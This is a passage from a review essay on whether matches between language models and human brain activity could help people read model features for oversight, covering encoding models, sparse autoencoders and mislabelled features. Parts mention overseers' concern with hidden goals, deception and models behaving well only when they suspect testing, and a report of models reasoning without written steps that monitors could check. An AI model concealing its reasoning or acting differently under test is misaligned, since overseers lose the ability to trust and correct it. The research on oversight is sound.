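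People learned the concepts in a short time, which suggests that the concepts were not very alien. They were "novel" because they were absent from human games, but a human brain could still grasp them. The study therefore does not show that people can learn any machine concept. It does show that people can find and learn to use a concept that was not already part of human knowledge, so oversight does not require a model's concepts to resemble human ones already.

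We may need new words for the same reason. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin terms for machine concepts instead of forcing them into human categories. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, applied this idea by adding a new word to a language model and training only that word's embedding on examples of a concept such as flattery or incorrect answers. People could then use the word in a prompt to control the concept.

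The team also asked the model to explain each new word. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. Many explanations made sense to people, but the team also found "machine-only synonyms", which seem unrelated to the concept to people but change the model's behaviour in a similar way. An explanation can therefore work as an instruction to the model and still mislead the person reading it. Overseers would have to test whether the explanation helps a person predict the model's behaviour, as well as whether it affects the model.

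### Similarity as a reason to expect short descriptions

A defender of the hopeful view can accept all of this and claim only that similarity may make it more likely that a concept has a short human description, though it guarantees nothing about any particular concept.

A concept in GPT-2 XL could in principle correspond to any direction in the model's 1,600-dimensional embedding space. Even if a description only had to identify a direction to within 60 degrees, which is a very loose standard, covering every direction would take at least about 10¹⁰⁰ descriptions, by a standard geometric estimate. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences, most of them nonsense. If a model's concepts were arbitrary directions, hardly any would have a ten-word description. So when people do find features they can describe briefly, something must have pushed the model towards concepts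 that human language already covers.

The rotation example does not refute this claim. It shows that a model with unreadable individual features *can* have the same brain score as a readable one, but the two may not be equally common among models that engineers train. Similarly, a constant feature may have a simple description even if it does not affect the score. If good learners tend to divide the world into the same concepts as people do, then a brain-like model could be a better place to look for readable concepts, even though the score cannot identify any of them.

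Convergence among models could also help, independent of the brain. If two models group the same inputs together, researchers could use descriptions from one as starting guesses for the other, which would save work each time a new model comes out. They would still need to check each guess, particularly for fine distinctions, where models agree less.

The main weakness of this reply is that the comparison with the brain may be unnecessary. Training a language model on an enormous amount of human writing strongly favors concepts that people have words for, so many of the model's concepts can already be expected to have short descriptions. A brain score adds information only if, among models with similar training and ability, those that match the brain better also have more concepts that people can describe accurately.

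## What the shared part contains and whether people can read it

Researchers need to know what a model and the brain have in common before they can tell whether brain-like models have more concepts that people can describe. Some have started to study why certain layers have higher brain scores than others, and which features within a layer predict brain activity.

### Why the middle layers fit best

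The layers that best predict brain activity are usually near the middle of a language model. In the podcast study, layer 22 of 48 did best. This is a little surprising, since the last layers are better at predicting the next word, which is what the model is trained to do.

Several researchers think brains and language models represent language in similar ways because both anticipate upcoming words. If prediction also explained the differences between layers, the layers that predict words best should also predict brain activity best. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested this on six language models, using fMRI recordings of three people and the ECoG recordings from the podcast study. They fitted a linear map from each layer's embeddings to the vocabulary and measured the surprisal of the next word. Surprisal fell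 steadily from the first layer to the last, but brain scores peaked between 40 and 70% of the way through. Across all layers of the language models, the rank correlation between surprisal and brain score was −0.63 for fMRI and −0.31 for ECoG, whereas a full explanation would need a value near −1.

A layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its embeddings vary, was a better guide. A car on a winding mountain road has a latitude, a longitude and an altitude, but the distance along the road is enough to locate it, so the road's intrinsic dimension is one. Similarly, a layer may use thousands of numbers per word while its embeddings vary in far fewer ways.

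Distances between neighbouring points reveal the intrinsic dimension. If points are spread evenly over d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r to the power d. To go from k neighbours to 2k, the distance must therefore grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/d, so

d = log 2 / log(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

On a flat sheet, a point's 2k-th nearest neighbour is about 1.41 times as far away as its k-th, but in 20 dimensions it is only 1.035 times as far. Cheng and colleagues used a refined version of this ratio to estimate dimension from 10,000 random 20-word passages of general text, not from the stories people heard in the scanner.

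For the language models, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and its brain score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. The layer with the highest dimension was usually the best brain predictor or next to it, and never more than five layers away. Cheng and Antonello (2024) had already seen this pattern in four models in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*. They proposed that a model first combines words into richer and more abstract features, which raises the dimension, and then narrows these down to a prediction of the next word. In OPT-1.3b, the brain score peaked at layer 17, where surprisal began to drop sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

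The correlations make the case look stronger than it is. Neighbouring layers are not independent, and any measure that rises to a single peak near the middle will correlate well with a brain score that does the same. Other results from Cheng and colleagues are more informative:

- **Training.** While Pythia was learning, its peak in dimension moved from layer to layer before settling at layer 13, where its fMRI score peaked too. The peak is therefore not just a fixed property of the middle of a transformer.
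- **Meaning.** Simple classifiers recovered properties related to meaning most accurately from layers near the peak. Surface properties of the text did not follow this pattern.
- **Random features.** The team also built features that contain no knowledge of language but have a higher dimension than the models' layers. These reached an fMRI score of only about 0.04, against more than 0.1 for the best layers.

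Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high intrinsic dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, some of which help to predict brain activity. They note that the dimension is only a count and does not identify the features. It may not always explain layers' scores either, since neither it nor surprisal did so in the three-language study by Yang, He and colleagues.

Word meaning may also account for much of the match. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kauf and colleagues found that word meaning contributes more to the match in the language network than sentence structure does. Models preserve much of this information from layer to layer, so on this account the differences between layers matter less than what the layers share.

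Each explanation would send an overseer to a different part of the model.

| If the match comes mainly from | the matching layers carry | so an overseer would look |
|---|---|---|
| predicting the next word | expectations about what comes next | in the late layers |
| abstraction | features built from the whole context | in the middle layers |
| word meaning | what the words in the text mean | in almost any layer |

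The evidence on layers favours abstraction over prediction, although models presumably build abstract features because these help them predict words. Cheng and colleagues accept this.

An overseer can find the middle layers without brain data, since intrinsic dimension can be computed from the model and some text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for readable features, partly because they expected to find abstract ones there. They used no brain data. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) strengthened and weakened individual features in Llama 3.1 and found, informally, that this worked best in the middle layers. Changes to early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and changes to late layers had little effect. So far, comparisons with the brain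 have mostly confirmed what researchers could already learn from the models about where to look.

### From embeddings to features

To learn what the match contains, researchers need inputs that they can describe. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to supply them. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an embedding x as a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

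f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W₂f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, and the offsets b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given word.

This second term distinguishes between sets of features that have the same brain score, such as the readable and rotated versions of the toy model with animal and plural features. An item with an animal value of 1 and a plural value of 0 has values of 0.71 and −0.71 after the rotation. The squares add up to 1 in both versions, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the readable version and 1.41 in the rotated one. A penalty on total activity therefore favours the readable version.

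Sparse features are often, but not always, easier to describe. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports that image-recognition networks matched people reasonably well on which objects are similar. But human raters could make sense of fewer of the networks' sparse dimensions than of the dimensions derived from people's own judgments.

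Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used SAE features in an encoding model. Eight people heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and took the embeddings from layer 12. An SAE turned each embedding of 2,304 numbers into about 32,000 features, which the researchers averaged over each sentence. They added the sentence's average surprisal as a separate input.

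With far more features than sentences, the regression had to be selective. The researchers first kept the 8,000 features most closely related to a voxel's responses, then applied the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights:

ŵ = argmin_w ‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ|wⱼ|

Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, whereas the lasso sets most of them to zero, leaving a short list of features. The researchers then fitted a ridge regression on those features plus surprisal and tested it on sentences used in neither step.

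On average, about 18 features per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as the ordinary embedding did. The lasso selected about as many numbers when the researchers ran it on the ordinary embedding, so the small number is not particular to SAE features. The advantage of the SAE is that a person can look up which texts activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

### What the features are about

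Lepori and colleagues first tried the method on voxels whose response patterns were already known from an earlier study of the same recordings. That study had found two main patterns. Some voxels respond more to sentences that are hard to process, and others respond according to whether a sentence is abstract or concrete. Lepori and colleagues took the 20 clearest examples of each type from each person.

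For the voxels that prefer difficult sentences, surprisal alone did as well as any set of features. This matters for oversight because anyone can calculate surprisal from the model's output without looking inside the model. A good score in these voxels is therefore no evidence that the model and the brain share any concept. This result is consistent with the finding that surprisal fails to explain which layers fit best, because how hard a sentence is and how well a layer predicts words are different quantities.

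Features did improve the predictions for the abstract and concrete voxels. Several of them recurred in person after person.

| Label | Text that activates the feature most | Role in the encoding models |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | descriptions of places and scenes | lowers the predicted response in 156 of 160 abstract voxels |
| Emotions | informal talk about feelings and relationships | raises it in 144 of 160 abstract voxels |
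| People | public figures involved in events | lowers it in abstract voxels, but is unreliable in concrete ones |
| Questions | questions about ideas, processes or existence | raises it in many voxels of the language network |
| Token count (two features) | sentences with few tokens | common throughout the language network |

These labels fit the earlier interpretation and refine it. The "people" feature shows that abstract and concrete voxels are not simply opposite ends of a single scale.

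The last row is a reason for caution, because one of the token-count features was among the two features that the language network's encoding models selected most often. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a sentence has more tokens when it contains rare words that the model splits into pieces. Much of what predicts the brain here is therefore the form and difficulty of the text, even after surprisal is included.

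Lepori and colleagues also used the features to describe voxels that neither pattern explained. Of 160 such voxels, 32 shared a set of ten features, mostly about relationships, actions by people, and pronouns. They then searched 1,490 other unexplained voxels for the same profile. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 voxels with that profile lay in an area at the left temporo-parietal junction that other studies link to thinking about other people's minds. The researchers did not test this function in their own participants. Still, the result is a good example of language-model features helping people to read the brain, although overseers need help reading the model.

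The study also bears on whether the brain's language regions form a sequence. Features that predicted one voxel predicted voxels in a different language region about as well (an average score of 0.50) as others in the same region (0.51). If each region matched its own stage in the model, the features should have transferred less well between regions, although the test is limited because all the features came from a single layer. The features improved prediction beyond surprisal most in the temporal regions and least in the middle frontal gyrus, where the gain was not significant. The same regions ranked highest and lowest in five people reading 1,000 sentences and in recordings of people listening to nine stories.

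The usual problems with test data are unlikely to explain these results. The main experiment used separate sentences in mixed order, and features from the wrong sentences gave worse predictions. For the stories, the researchers tested on a whole story at a time and left out the first 100 seconds.

The lists of features for individual voxels are less reliable. When the researchers divided the sentences into two halves, 11 of the 15 most common features were the same in both. But a single voxel's two lists shared, on average, only about 20% of all the features that appeared on either. People can therefore say with some confidence what a population of voxels responds to, but not why a particular voxel has its 18 features.

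### The most general features do most of the work

The study used a Matryoshka SAE, with its features divided into five sets. The first set has to roughly reconstruct the embedding by itself, and each later set adds detail that the earlier ones missed. The first set therefore holds the most general features. It has 128 features, only 0.4% of the total.

The encoding models used these 128 features far out of proportion to their number. On their own, they predicted the language network better than the more than 30,000 other features did. The match between brain and model thus seems to depend on broad distinctions, such as whether a sentence is about people or places. This fits the evidence that different models converge more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions.

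However, the design makes fine features hard to detect. Only 5,921 features (24%) in the last and most detailed set were active in any of the 200 sentences, and just 37 were active in 50 or more. A feature that appears in two or three sentences can hardly improve a regression, even if the brain represents the same thing. Lepori and colleagues note that each set has a similar number of features (37 to 51) active in at least 50 sentences, so a shortage of active features cannot be the whole explanation. This answers the objection only for common features.

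Lepori and colleagues' second caveat is that a voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so general features may predict it well simply because it is a coarse measure. If a few neurons represented something specific, the signal from their neighbours would mask theirs. Lepori and colleagues reply that a coarse set of features could also have failed to predict the brain. That is true, so the match with general features is a real finding, but the lack of a match with specific features could still be due to the scanner's coarse resolution.

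### How much of the match is describable meaning?

Two other studies estimate how much of the match consists of meaning. The first estimate is more striking but needs more qualification. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and of a Llama model. GPT-4 sorted the features into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other types, and two graduate students checked a sample of 500 per layer. The brain data came from eight people who listened to about six hours of stories, and the team held out whole stories for testing.

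At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, the semantic features alone reached a brain score of 0.285, 94% of the 0.304 that all the features reached together. Other subsets also did fairly well, so the 94% does not show that the other features barely matter.

| Features used, GPT-2 XL layer 24 | Brain score | Share of the full score | Share of the explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% | 100% |
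| Semantic only | 0.285 | 94% | 88% |
| As many random features | 0.198 | 65% | 42% |
| Everything except semantic | 0.189 | 62% | 39% |

About 41% of the features at this layer counted as semantic, and a random selection of the same size recovers 65% of the full score. The features overlap in what they can predict, so the shares add up to well over 100%. Guo and colleagues also give a more cautious figure, attributing 52% of the total to variance that only the semantic features explain, which still makes meaning the largest component by far.

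The share of lexical features was highest at the input (55%), that of semantic features at layer 24 (41%), and that of prediction-related features at layer 44 (37%). These feature types give a rough description of the two-phase account in words, which intrinsic dimension could not provide. But the description covers only the order of the model's layers. Nobody has shown that features of these types predict brain activity at successively later moments.

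Guo and colleagues' main claim is about which brain regions match which kinds of meaning. They derived ten predictions from earlier neuroscience, for example that features for emotion should match anterior temporal areas. They report that seven of 25 possible pairings were significant and that six of those seven were among the ten predicted, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. However, they name eight pairings when describing the result, all of them predicted. They also report that removing the semantic features lowered the explained variance by 0.14, which is more than the 0.092 that the full model explained. These inconsistencies need to be clarified before anyone relies on the two results, although the comparison between types of features does not depend on them.

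"Semantic" is also a very broad category, so we can know that a feature is semantic without knowing what it means. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, avoid this problem by starting with 65 properties that psychologists can define in advance, such as colour, motion, duration and pleasantness. Four language models rated each content word in its context on every property. In earlier work, such ratings had reached 75 to 81% of the noise ceiling when compared with the judgments of 921 people.

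Seven people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. Kolling and Toneva predicted their brain activity from layer 15 of Llama 2, from the 65 properties, and from both together. If r²_L, r²_S and r²_LS are the shares of variance that the three encoding models explain on a held-out story, then

shared = r²_L + r²_S − r²_LS

Across the whole brain, Llama 2 explained 0.039 of the variance, the properties explained 0.028, and the two together explained about 0.039. The properties therefore added almost nothing beyond Llama 2, and the shared part is 0.028, or 71% of what Llama 2 explained.

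This is the best evidence so far that most of the match consists of things people can put into words, but it has limits. Kolling and Toneva studied one layer of one model and tested it on one story. An explained variance of 0.039 corresponds to a brain score of about 0.2, so the 71% is a large share of a small quantity. Two of the four models that rated the words belong to the same family as Llama 2, so the ratings might contain some information specific to that family, although the check against human judgments makes this less likely to matter.

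Some of the shared 71% could also come from word rate, the number of words each brain image covers. The researchers added up the ratings of all the content words in each image, so images that cover more words tend to get higher values on every property. Llama 2's embeddings can carry information about the number of words too. Kolling and Toneva examined how word rate affects the correlations between the properties and found that the correlations mostly reflect meaning. That is reassuring about the properties, but it does not show how much of the 71% would remain after correcting for word rate.

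The remaining 29% may still be readable. Llama 2 had at least 256 words of context, while the ratings were based on only ten tokens, so the difference may partly be information from earlier in the story that people could describe. However, the ten most concrete properties, such as face, body and music, shared more variance with Llama 2 than the ten most abstract ones, such as cognition, benefit and needs. This held across the whole brain and in three of four language-related areas.

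An overseer needs to identify a part of the model and describe that same part accurately, and neither approach establishes both. Lepori and colleagues can identify a feature inside the model, but they named it afterwards from examples. Kolling and Toneva have clear descriptions, but these are ratings of the text and do not correspond to any identified part of Llama 2.

### Do different features matter at different moments?

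All these studies used fMRI, which is too slow to show whether the brain matches different features at different moments. In *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) used ECoG recordings of people listening to a spoken narrative. In the ordinary embeddings, the same dimensions seemed to matter in every region and at every moment, which they attribute to each dimension carrying several kinds of information. After they separated these with an SAE and selected features with the lasso, different features predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and different features predicted activity before and after the start of a word.

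This seems to conflict with Lepori and colleagues' finding that language regions share their features, but they compared only regions within the language network, whereas the superior temporal gyrus includes areas that process speech sounds. Averaging over whole sentences would also hide any differences in timing.

The method could in principle show what the hierarchy match consists of. Researchers would list and describe the features that predict early and late brain responses, then check whether the early ones become prominent in early layers and the late ones in late layers. Different features predict brain activity before and after a word starts, but this does not yet establish such an order, because the features that predict activity before a word could simply describe the previous word. The same explanation could apply to the early layers in the podcast study.

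### When a label is wrong

A feature may have a clear and consistent function that its label, however convincing, does not describe. Ronge and colleagues looked at features of Llama 3.1 that another language model had labelled. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

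Another feature was labelled as representing exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also active on the exposure of a photograph. A "Morocco" feature responded to other words containing "mor". Some labels held up well, including those for regret, lists and hypothetical statements. A different coffee feature, from layer 18, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese texts. Ronge and colleagues selected their examples, so their study shows that labels can fail but not how often they do.

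The usual way of producing labels makes such errors easy to miss. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, then uses it to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, 990 about coffee and 10 about coffins. If 50 of them are sampled at random, there is a 60% chance, roughly, that none mention coffins. The label "coffee" then gets an excellent score, and to find the error someone would have to think of testing passages about coffins.

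The labels in the brain studies have been tested even less. Lepori and colleagues wrote theirs by hand after reading the passages that activated each feature most, and did not check whether a person could use the labels to predict the feature's activity on new sentences. These passages can mislead, because a feature may respond to something broader or quite different when it is only weakly active. In Guo and colleagues' sample, annotators disagreed with 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic, even though the choice was between only five broad types. Labels like these are good enough for finding patterns across many features and voxels, where errors partly cancel out, but a single wrong label could mislead an overseer who relies on that feature.

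### The missing comparison

The studies show that people can give plausible names to many of the features that predict brain activity, but not that these features are easier to read than the rest of the model. Someone hoping to use brain data for oversight would need to know whether they are.

The comparison would have to be between equally general features. Features that are active in many sentences have more chances to predict brain activity, and they may also be easier to name because people have words for broad topics. If brain-predictive features were more readable, it might be only because they are more general. In that case, an overseer could select general features without using brain recordings.

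No study found so far makes this comparison for language models. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (2026) nearly provides the materials for one. Its method learns features from fMRI recordings and a language model together, then sorts them into shared, brain-specific and model-specific groups. Language about the body, family and action tended to be brain-specific, while colloquial expressions tended to be model-specific. People can evidently describe some features in both of these groups, so a feature does not have to be shared to be readable. The remaining step would be to measure how readable each group is.

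Vision research has gone further. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed how 162 vision models represent 22,248 photographs of objects. They reduced each model's representations to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. For about a thousand representative dimensions, they showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values and asked what the photographs had in common.

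Raters found no common theme in 78% of the most model-specific dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in macaque visual cortex and people's judgments of which objects are similar. In vision, then, the dimensions that models share are easier to read and are associated with a better match to brains, as the hopeful view would predict.

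In the same study, a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the way a model organised the photographs (a correlation of 0.01). The unreadable dimensions are therefore not just minor ones, and someone who can read only the shared part of a model is missing parts that matter as much. The readability ratings also call for caution, because raters only had to see a theme in the top photographs, which is the same weak test that lets a coffin feature pass as a coffee feature.

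Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used a stricter test. They showed people examples of what activates an SAE feature in a vision model, then asked them to click where the feature would be active in a new image. Other participants described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and six models.

The scores ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where guessing gives 50. The four general-purpose models all scored below a conventional image classifier of the same size, and performance on other tasks did not explain the difference. Features were more readable in models whose features were active in small, well-defined parts of an image, and in models that agreed with people about broad categories of objects. Agreement with people on fine perceptual distinctions was not associated with readability.

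This is close to a direct test of the hopeful view, except that it uses human judgments instead of brain recordings. The result partly supports that view, because resemblance to people correlates with readability, but only at the level of broad categories. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, and one unusual model could change the result. People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about the features of Meta's DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking test.

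Researchers could run a similar test on language models with existing data. The first set of features in Lepori and colleagues' SAE includes 122 that were active in their sentences, all of similar generality. Researchers could divide these into those that predict the brain well and those that don't, match the two groups for how often their features are active, and ask people to describe each feature. Other people would then use the descriptions to predict which new sentences activate the feature, including sentences chosen to expose errors like the one in the coffin example. With 61 features in each group, the test could probably detect a difference if 80% of the descriptions were accurate in one group and 60% in the other, but not a much smaller difference. If the descriptions of the brain-predictive features were clearly more accurate, that would be the first direct evidence that brain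 recordings can help people choose which parts of a language model to read.

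## Whether the match reaches the concepts overseers worry about

Even if brain recordings could help people find readable features, those might not be the features an overseer needs. An overseer wants to know whether a system has a hidden goal, is deceiving its users, or is behaving well only because it suspects it is being tested. Most of the brain data come from people lying still and following a story, and the match is incomplete even in that setting.

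### Where the predictions fail

In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a story where a language model predicts brain activity worst. They used MEG recordings of people reading two chapters of a *Harry Potter* novel one word at a time, and of one person listening to six personal stories. They used an encoding model to predict the response to each word from layer 7 of GPT-2 XL. They tested it on contiguous stretches of text and calculated the squared difference between predicted and recorded activity for every word.

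To find a pattern in these errors, they compared the 100 sentences with the largest average error to 100 that the model predicted well. GPT-3 proposed differences between the two groups, and a second language model checked each proposal on sentences that had been held back. For the novel, most of the ten best-supported proposals concerned feelings or relationships, such as emotional intensity, body language and conflict between characters. Another concerned characters interacting with their environment.

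Zhou and colleagues sum these up as two themes, social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. Both may be hard to learn from text. People learn how objects behave mainly by seeing and handling them, and reading about people, places or tools activates some of the same visual areas as encountering them.

Support for the themes is uneven. Two of the ten proposals were about complex sentences, and one tied for the highest score. The proposal about the environment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). For the spoken stories, only one of the top ten was significant, and it was about fiction or exaggeration.

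The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, or trained it further, on two narrower sets of examples. A social version learned from 33,400 questions about people's feelings and reactions, and a physical version learned from 16,100 questions about everyday physical tasks. Between roughly 50 and 300 milliseconds after a word appeared, the social version predicted brain activity better than the original model at most sensors, and the physical version did so at almost all of them. Outside this window, the physical version was worse than the original nearly everywhere. Predictions improved more for words that human raters had marked as social or physical than for other words. Better text prediction in general does not explain the gains, because neither version had improved at it.

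The comparison between kinds of words may mislead because it uses squared errors, which depend on the size of the response. Suppose that responses to neutral words have a variance of 1 and responses to emotional words a variance of 4. An encoding model that captures half the variance of each does equally well on both, but leaves squared errors of 0.5 and 2. If fine-tuning raises the captured share to 60% for both, the errors fall by 0.1 and 0.4, so the emotional words seem to benefit four times as much. Zhou and colleagues measured the overall improvement with correlations, which don't depend on the size of the response.

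GPT-2 XL also received only the 19 preceding words, while the readers knew everything that had happened in the chapter. Some of the model's apparent gaps in social understanding may therefore be due to not having the plot. The errors also come from an early layer of a 2019 model, so deeper layers or newer models may not have the same gaps.

The method has a more basic limit for oversight. Zhou and colleagues point out that it finds information present in the brain recordings but missing from the model. Overseers usually worry about things the model computes that a listener's brain does not.

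### The match levels off while abilities grow

A model also keeps acquiring abilities after its brain score has stopped rising. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on about 300 billion tokens. They compared each model with the brain's language network at 34 points during training, using five datasets from people reading or listening. They took the same number of values from each model's activity so that larger models would have no built-in advantage, choosing the values that responded most selectively to language.

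The match barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply until about 8 billion, which is less than 3% of the training text, then stayed level. Shen and colleagues had seen a similar early plateau with brain responses to photographs. But they used CKA, which AlKhamissi and colleagues found unsuitable for their language data because it gave random strings of tokens about the same score as real text.

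AlKhamissi and colleagues used a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) to find out what the models were learning before and after the plateau. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet are here" is right and "the keys to the cabinet is here" is wrong. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to understand and deal with the world, such as working out that a guest who asks whether there is any cake left probably wants some.

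The formal competence tests covered grammar, mostly with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. The functional tests covered world knowledge and social, physical and common-sense reasoning, and included the two question sets that Zhou and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Formal scores levelled off early, much like the brain match, while functional scores kept rising. The brain match was significantly more closely related to formal competence than to functional competence.

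Planning, persuading and deceiving all depend on functional competence. If this result holds generally, a model can become much better at all three while its brain score stays the same.

The evidence that the match consists of grammar in particular is weaker. Anything a model learns early and retains, including the meanings of common words, will produce a similar curve. Kauf and colleagues found that word meaning contributes more to the match than sentence structure does.

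The contrast between the brain match and functional competence is also less clear in SmolLM2, a small model from another family. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, its average brain score rose from 0.50 to 0.54 of the noise ceiling, and its functional score from 0.52 to 0.57. Both scores fluctuated, so neither rise means much. Its brain scores also differed widely between datasets. SmolLM2 reached the ceiling in one reading dataset but never got above 0.26 in one listening dataset or 0.05 in the other, so for this model at least, the plateau is mainly a result about reading.

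A model's brain score can stay stable while its behaviour becomes less like people's. Early in training, the words to which the Pythia models gave the lowest probability tended to be those that 180 people read most slowly. This relation weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

### Brain areas outside the language network

The match may level off only because researchers are looking at the wrong part of the brain. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) summarises work by Fedorenko and colleagues which found that the language network is not active during arithmetic or tasks about other people's beliefs. People with damage confined to this network can lose their language and still calculate, reason and understand what others think. If anything in the brain corresponds to a model's plans or deceptions, it is probably at least partly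 outside this network.

Two other networks are the obvious candidates. The multiple-demand network is active when people work on difficult problems of many kinds, and the theory-of-mind network is active when they think about what others believe or want. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect a model's match with the multiple-demand network to track its functional competence, but they could not test this because the texts in public datasets do not reliably engage these networks. People's responses to those texts therefore differ too much to serve as a standard for a model. Experiments that do engage the networks tend to compare a block of easy problems with a block of hard ones. This gives one measurement per condition, but fitting an encoding model requires one for each sentence or problem.

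The only outside area they examined was the primary visual cortex, where the match stayed flat throughout training. This is a useful control because it shows that the early rise does not occur everywhere in the brain, but it provides no evidence about reasoning. AlKhamissi told the magazine Foom that models' similarity to the brain is "also getting better—probably", but that researchers aren't sure.

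### Speaking as well as listening

In a conversation, people have to decide what to say and why. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) analysed fMRI recordings of seven Japanese speakers who talked from inside the scanner with a partner outside it about subjects such as family and happy moments. It used three language models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, all adapted to Japanese and trained to hold conversations. The middle layers predicted brain activity best during both speaking and listening, and including more of the preceding dialogue improved the predictions.

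The researchers then removed particular kinds of information from the embeddings and measured how much worse the predictions became. The removal method alters each layer as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from recovering a given set of labels. One set of labels was dialogue acts, which describe the purpose of an utterance, such as asking a question or showing that one is listening.

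| Information removed, layer 13 of the Llama model | Drop in brain score, speaking | Drop in brain score, listening |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the utterance | 8% | 8% |
| Words used | 42% | 34% |
| Parts of speech | 29% | 30% |
| Dialogue acts | 26% | 31% |

These percentages overlap. Someone who says "yeah" produces a short utterance, a particular word and a particular dialogue act, so removing one kind of information also removes some of the others. The sets of labels range from 6 to 1,000 dimensions, and removing a larger set can take more out of the embedding.

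Nakagi and colleagues therefore removed the simpler kinds of information first, then measured what each further kind added. Dialogue acts tended to matter most in higher-order areas, including parts of the frontal cortex, in both speaking and listening. The researchers suggest these areas may belong to the multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks, but they inferred this from anatomy and did not locate the networks in each participant.

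This is about as close as the brain studies come to intentions, and it is evidence that the match involves more than grammar and vocabulary. But a dialogue act is the *apparent* purpose of an utterance. A truthful answer and a lie would normally get the same label, because the speaker presents both as information. The participants were also making small talk. Nakagi and colleagues note that real dialogue can have other goals, such as persuading someone or reaching an agreement. Speakers have more reason to conceal something in those situations.

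### When models take longer where people do

A dispute in the journal *PNAS* concerns a different resemblance, between how hard people and reasoning models seem to work. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues compared such models with people on seven tasks. The models tended to write more tokens on problems that took people longer. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning behaviour aligns strongly with humans', including in its "processing cost".

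In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) replied that the correlation need not come from similar reasoning. If a model writes more because a harder problem needs more work, cutting the reasoning short should make its answers worse. They tested this on six of the tasks with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using settings from no written reasoning to a great deal. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as single digits, while people took longer over the two-digit sums.

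Their alternative explanation is that developers train these models on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions. A model may have learned how long solutions usually are for problems of a given difficulty, without needing that length to solve them.

The experiment does not rule out the conclusion of de Varda and colleagues. Vankov and colleagues tested only one model, and if the problems were easy for it, it could have solved them within its layers and written the steps down anyway. Even then, models and people might agree about which problems are hard. But that agreement would not show that they solve the problems in the same way, and the written steps would be a poor record of how the model solved them.

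More recent models can do a lot of work without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models solve mathematics problems without showing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. The length of a model's written reasoning is therefore becoming a worse guide to how much it has computed, whether or not that length resembles human thinking time.

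Vankov and colleagues make the same complaint about brain scores. They cite a study of image models in which researchers altered the pictures and found that the predictions of brain activity depended more on the backgrounds than on the objects.

### The models in the studies and the models in use

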